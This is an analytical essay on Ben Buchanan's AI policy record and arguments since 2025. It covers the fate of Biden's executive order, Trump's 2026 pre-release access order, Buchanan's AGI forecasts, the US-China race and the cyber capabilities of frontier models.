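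Buchanan has said that a chief executive estimated the work of complying at about one employee-day a year. When the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, it estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies. That averages at least 333 hours per company, or roughly 40 working days. The proposed rule would have required quarterly reports and answers to follow-up questions, which may explain part of the difference. Even the higher figure is tiny for a company that can afford tens of thousands of H100s. The companies had more reason to fear that a later administration would require them to get permission, rather than just report, than to fear the paperwork.

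### Revocation and what survived

Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The reporting duty ended, and Commerce never completed the permanent rule. Six weeks earlier, Buchanan had told CSIS that he expected "far more continuity than not continuity", with disagreement mainly over domestic agencies. The revocation went further than he had predicted, but some of the order's results outlasted it, including the chief AI officers, whom the Trump administration kept.

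The Trump administration also kept the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it still tests advanced models. In 2024 Buchanan said he did not see why such work should not be bipartisan, and it has continued under presidents of both parties.

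But the center is weak. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent leader since. It has also stopped publishing its research.

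Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Trump's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. An official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move may bring the testers more influence and money, but it also makes it easier for the White House to suppress findings it dislikes. Under Biden, the institute was part of a standards agency, at some distance from the president's staff.

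The memorandum's status is harder to establish. Buchanan told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that he did not know its status. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which has much the same purpose. It directs officials to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals" and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, controllable and lawful. The Congressional Research Service describes it without saying whether it replaced Biden's memorandum or whether the framework's prohibitions still apply. The policy of adopting frontier models has clearly survived, but the limits on their use may not have.

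### Access to models before release in 2026

Trump returned to the testing of frontier models in June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. His order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (EO 14409, Federal Register, 2026) set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their most capable models. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in EO 14110, though the emphasis has moved from AI safety in general to cybersecurity.

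| | EO 14110 (2023) | EO 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those with cyber abilities above a classified threshold |
| Who applies the threshold | The developer, from its own figures | The director of the NSA |
| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures and test results | Access to the model itself |
| Timing | Continuing reports | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
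| Legal duty on the company | Yes | No |

The new threshold avoids the main objection to the old one. The NSA measures what a model can do, so a model would qualify only if it were dangerous, whatever its size. But a developer cannot calculate in advance whether its model will qualify, and outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible. Early access also gives officials more than a company's own report would. The closest precedent from Buchanan's time is the AI Safety Institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

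Trump's order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from the public until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing it broadly.

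In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that these steps amount to licensing. A company that has seen the government force a rival's product off the market will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request. The think tank is left-leaning and Conner is openly hostile to Trump, but OpenAI's account of its launch supports his main point. Conner also notes that Biden's order imposed only two main kinds of regulation, on AI developers and on cloud companies, and that both were small by comparison.

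The charge of executive overreach therefore applies more strongly to the 2026 arrangements than to EO 14110. Biden published his threshold and the duties it triggered, and never claimed the power to delay a release. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) criticizes Trump's order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. The administration completed the voluntary framework in August but has not published it. Outsiders still do not know which models it covers or whether companies may share those models with foreign governments, as Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026). By late June, some in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

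## His arguments since 2025 on AGI, China and cyber operations

Since leaving the White House in January 2025, Buchanan has argued that very capable AI is only a few years away, that the United States must stay ahead of China, and that the US government is adopting the technology too slowly. When Ezra Klein interviewed him in March 2025, Klein told listeners that no AI company was paying Buchanan. By the end of the year he was advising Anthropic, as he has disclosed. The company stands to gain from several policies he recommends.

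### A forecast without a plan

Klein began *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* by reporting that people in AI companies and in government now expected AGI within two to three years, and he thought they were right. Buchanan's own forecast was vaguer. He dislikes the term AGI but said it would fit the systems of "the next couple of years", which would quite likely arrive during Trump's presidency. But when Klein asked what he meant, Buchanan gave the usual definition of AGI and was not sure anyone would "quite see that in the next four years or so". He expected something close to it that would beat people at some tasks and take over key parts of demanding jobs.

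Klein's period runs until March 2028 and Trump's term until January 2029, so neither forecast has failed. Progress so far fits Buchanan's weaker version. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models.

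In late 2025 Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he saw no sign of progress slowing. His best evidence was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that invents and improves algorithms. He said that people had multiplied matrices (the grids of numbers used throughout AI training) the same way for more than 50 years, and that AlphaEvolve "found a way to do it 23% better".

Google's 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve describes two separate results, which Buchanan treated as one. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers, a saving of about 2 per cent. The 23 per cent he cited was the average speed-up of one piece of software that multiplies matrices while Google trains its Gemini models, and it shortened the training by 1 per cent. AI did help to build better AI, as Buchanan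 said, but the gain was much smaller than his figure suggests.

Klein's main complaint was that people who expect AI to be the most transformative technology in history give vague answers when he asks what to do about it. He said the Biden administration had left almost everything to the companies' goodwill, and he wondered whether the policy debate was about anything at all. Buchanan answered that officials need to understand a problem before they act on it. He saw no contradiction in recognizing where the trends led "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He made an exception for the chip controls because they gained time, and he said bodies such as the AI Safety Institute would help later officials decide how much to regulate.

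This is a good reason not to write detailed rules years ahead, but it doesn't justify having no options ready, since governments make contingency plans because they do not know what will happen. The lack of options was most obvious on jobs. Klein suggested that new companies built around AI might triple unemployment among marketing graduates, and asked what the White House had considered. Buchanan said that he and his colleagues had talked to economists, but that only Congress could do anything robust, so the work had been mostly "an intellectual exercise". He doubted that retraining was the answer and was wary of a universal basic income, because he thinks people need something meaningful to do each day, but he offered no alternative.

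### The grand bargain

That autumn, Buchanan came closer to a plan in *The AI Grand Bargain*, a Foreign Affairs essay he wrote with his former White House colleague Tantum Collins. Buchanan and Collins (2025) argued that American companies had gone about as far as they could without more help from the state. They proposed that the government speed up the building of power plants and transmission lines, welcome foreign researchers and help companies defend themselves against spies. In return, the companies would help the military and the intelligence agencies use frontier models, and would work with the government on safety testing.

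Buchanan and Collins base their case for more electricity on Anthropic's estimate that the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. If companies cannot get it at home, they may train their models in the Gulf, where a host government could switch them off. China already produces more than twice as much electricity as the United States. In some months it has added over 90 gigawatts of clean capacity, almost double what Buchanan and Collins say American AI companies will need in the next several years.

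That comparison overstates China's new power supply, because a data centre draws power day and night and much of the new Chinese capacity is solar. If the panels produce 15 per cent of their maximum on average, 90 gigawatts of them supply about 13.5 gigawatts, or roughly a quarter of what the American companies need. Adding that much in a month is still remarkable, and the essay's main point about American delays holds.

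On immigration, Buchanan and Collins cite a Georgetown study that found 70 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States came from abroad. They criticize Trump for promising green cards to foreign graduates during his campaign and then putting a $100,000 fee on applications for skilled-worker visas.

Their argument about spies covers the theft of both model weights and the algorithmic tricks that companies discover for training a model with less computing power. These tricks would be especially valuable to Chinese developers who are short of chips. Buchanan had told Klein that people discuss such techniques at San Francisco house parties. The government could warn companies about hacking attempts, help them vet foreign staff and advise them on security.

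Under the bargain, the government would take on more than the companies. Buchanan told Klein that the AI companies rarely lobbied him for particular policies, but that energy was the nearest thing to a specific request, so the bargain would give them what they wanted. In return, the companies would sell their models to the Pentagon and continue voluntary testing. Only those doing national security work would have to meet strict security standards. Buchanan and Collins accept that the government may one day need sweeping regulation, for instance if a single person could use AI to cause a catastrophe, but they leave it out of the bargain.

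Buchanan and Collins end with the railways, which Buchanan had also cited to Klein as evidence that the right safety measures let an industry move faster. They rightly credit the government with rules on air brakes and couplings, but wrongly count standard track gauges among its safety requirements. Congress set the gauge for the first transcontinental line, but the southern railways changed theirs in 1886 by agreement among themselves.

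A dispute over military use soon tested the bargain. Anthropic refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". On 4 March 2026 the Pentagon formally notified the company that it was a supply chain risk. Rosen (2026), in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, calls this step unprecedented against an American company. Federal codes define such a risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the designation covered only customers who used Claude models as a direct part of their military contracts.

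Buchanan and Collins had written that limits on surveillance and other abuses were essential to earning the companies' trust. They did not say who would decide when a company and the Pentagon disagreed about those limits, and the dispute suggests that such a bargain will not last without a way to settle these disagreements. They also wanted the administration to strengthen the Commerce Department's safety testing center, but by November 2026 the center's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

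### Three contests and the tank

Buchanan told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that the United States and China are competing to make the best AI models, spread them around the world, and use them for national security. He thinks the United States could succeed at building frontier models and still fall behind. His example is the tank, which Britain and France invented during the First World War, but German commanders worked out how to use it, and their armoured divisions overran France in 1940.

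The history supports him, since the Allies had more tanks than Germany in 1940 and lost largely because of how they organised and used them. The analogy is less exact about time, because European armies had two decades to think about the tank, while a frontier model goes out of date within months. Buchanan therefore asks how quickly an intelligence agency can put a new model from Google or Anthropic onto its classified networks, and how far it will redesign its work around what the model can do.

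David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, estimated in June 2026 that the United States led China in AI by six to nine months, as Moriarty reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the lead at two to three months, down from an earlier 12 to 14 months. By either estimate, an agency that took a year to adopt a new model would waste the whole lead. Buchanan made much the same point about the chip controls. He thinks they gain time but earn "zero points" if the government does not use that time.

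He is less certain about the remedy. He would like an equivalent of Hyman Rickover, the admiral who brought nuclear power to the US Navy, and regretted that the NSA had lost its chief AI officer, Vinh Nguyen. But he has never worked in the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, and said he was not qualified to redesign their work.

### Mythos, attackers and defenders

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Buchanan returned to his original subject, cybersecurity. Mythos had found flaws in every major operating system and browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model first to about 40 companies, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before other AI developers built comparable models.

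In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a discussion with the former Pentagon official Michael Sulmeyer, Buchanan recalled a paper he had written at Georgetown. The paper examined the steps of an intrusion that Rob Joyce, an NSA hacking chief, had described in public: reconnaissance, breaking in, staying hidden, moving through the network and producing an effect. It concluded that AI could in theory help with every step. Buchanan said this conclusion was "far more robust" now that Mythos had completed a simulated intrusion that would have taken a person ten hours. He still thought hacking was better for shaping than for signaling, because a government with such a tool would want to keep it quiet.

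Buchanan said that if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone, it would have helped attackers most. Defenders have to fix a flaw and then get the fix installed, and the operators of power plants and other infrastructure may run their systems for months or years without a break. He expects defenders to benefit in the long run, because a developer with a perfect tool for finding flaws could run it before releasing any code. He had told ChinaTalk in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about reaching that point after a substantial transition.

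The results of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest he had promoted in government, give his argument some support. Teams built automated systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software. At the final in August 2025, DARPA announced that the systems had found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, and had also found 18 real ones. Machines can therefore do much of the defender's technical work, but the contest could not test whether the owners of old systems would install the repairs.

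His claim that Mythos was by far the best automated system at both finding and exploiting flaws needs some qualification. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

Buchanan also doubted that AI hacking had reached its limit, and later results have proved him right. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. Even so, no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until Mythos did in April. Buchanan had also predicted that export controls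 would limit access to such abilities "for a while", but Astra's success does not test that prediction because OpenAI is an American company.

His most pessimistic remark, about proving code secure, has become outdated the fastest. When the interviewer, Jordan Schneider, asked whether anyone could ever be certain that code was secure, Buchanan pointed to formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program cannot misbehave in a specified way. He imagined developers routinely releasing proven code in five or ten years, or perhaps sooner with AI, but said "We are nowhere near that right now".

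Six months later, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, had taken 20 person-years. The new proofs are narrow, and those for one library rule out memory errors only in single-threaded test programs with inputs up to a set size. Code that is secure by default is still some way off, but Buchanan seems to have underestimated how quickly AI would make such proofs practical.

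He expects biology to be next, and predicted "a Mythos moment for bio". Mythos is a general-purpose model, so he took its hacking skill as evidence that AI would soon be very good at other things too. In November OpenAI showed that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, which usually requires specialised models. This supports his reasoning about general skill, though designing a useful protein is a long way from making a weapon. He doubted that international norms would restrain terrorist groups.

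### Agreements, companies and the idea of a race

The journalist Robert Wright objects that Buchanan ignores the possibility of agreements with China. Klein raised a related worry, that choking off China's chip supply was "pretty damn antagonistic" and might have made China a more intense competitor. Buchanan replied that refusing to sell a technology is not a declaration of war, or even of a cold war. He wanted the United States to use its lead to work on safety and coordination, possibly with China, and pointed to the Geneva talks.

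He does not reject agreements with China, but he has not explained what one should contain or how large a lead the United States would need before negotiating. In the Foreign Affairs essay, he and Collins propose setting standards with other democracies but do not propose an agreement with China. The omission is odd because his first book was about how one state's precautions alarm another.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues that talk of AGI serves the companies building it. Buchanan told Klein that he had seen the trends while "decidedly not in a corporate position", and that the companies had not asked for the reporting duty in EO 14110 or known it was coming. His best defence is that he was writing about the importance of compute in 2020, when he worked at a university. But his views now closely match those of Anthropic, which he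 advises. The company's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies have limited time to secure their lead over China.

ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes that a short period will decide the contest, and points out that Amodei had earlier expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. A writer for the Lowy Institute doubts that AI will bring a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a technology that would let its owner dominate the world. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* considers such a large lead unlikely for either country. Asia Society adds that AI has no finish line, and that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

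These arguments are weaker against Buchanan's version than against Anthropic's, because he describes three continuing contests and his account doesn't require them to have an end point. He told ChinaTalk that he would never advise a country to "bank its entire future on superintelligence", and that cutting China off from chips was only the beginning of the competition.

Transformer doubts that China is racing to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for the technology, does not mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power. The government mainly wants to spread AI through industry. This weakens the case for racing China to AGI, but it gives Buchanan more reason to worry about adoption, because a country that concentrates on using AI could do well in two of his three contests even with slightly weaker models.

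Buchanan and Collins's *The Bitter Struggle* (2026), which Penguin Random House listed for publication on 10 November, seems to raise the stakes again. The publisher's description says that whoever wields AI that outperforms people at virtually every cognitive task will "gain a power unlike any in history", and that the next few years may decide the next few decades. It also says the deepest conflict will be inside democracies, which will have to choose between security and liberty and between speed and caution. Publishers write such descriptions to sell books, but the critics' doubts about a decisive lead apply more strongly to the claim about unprecedented power than to anything Buchanan told Klein or ChinaTalk.
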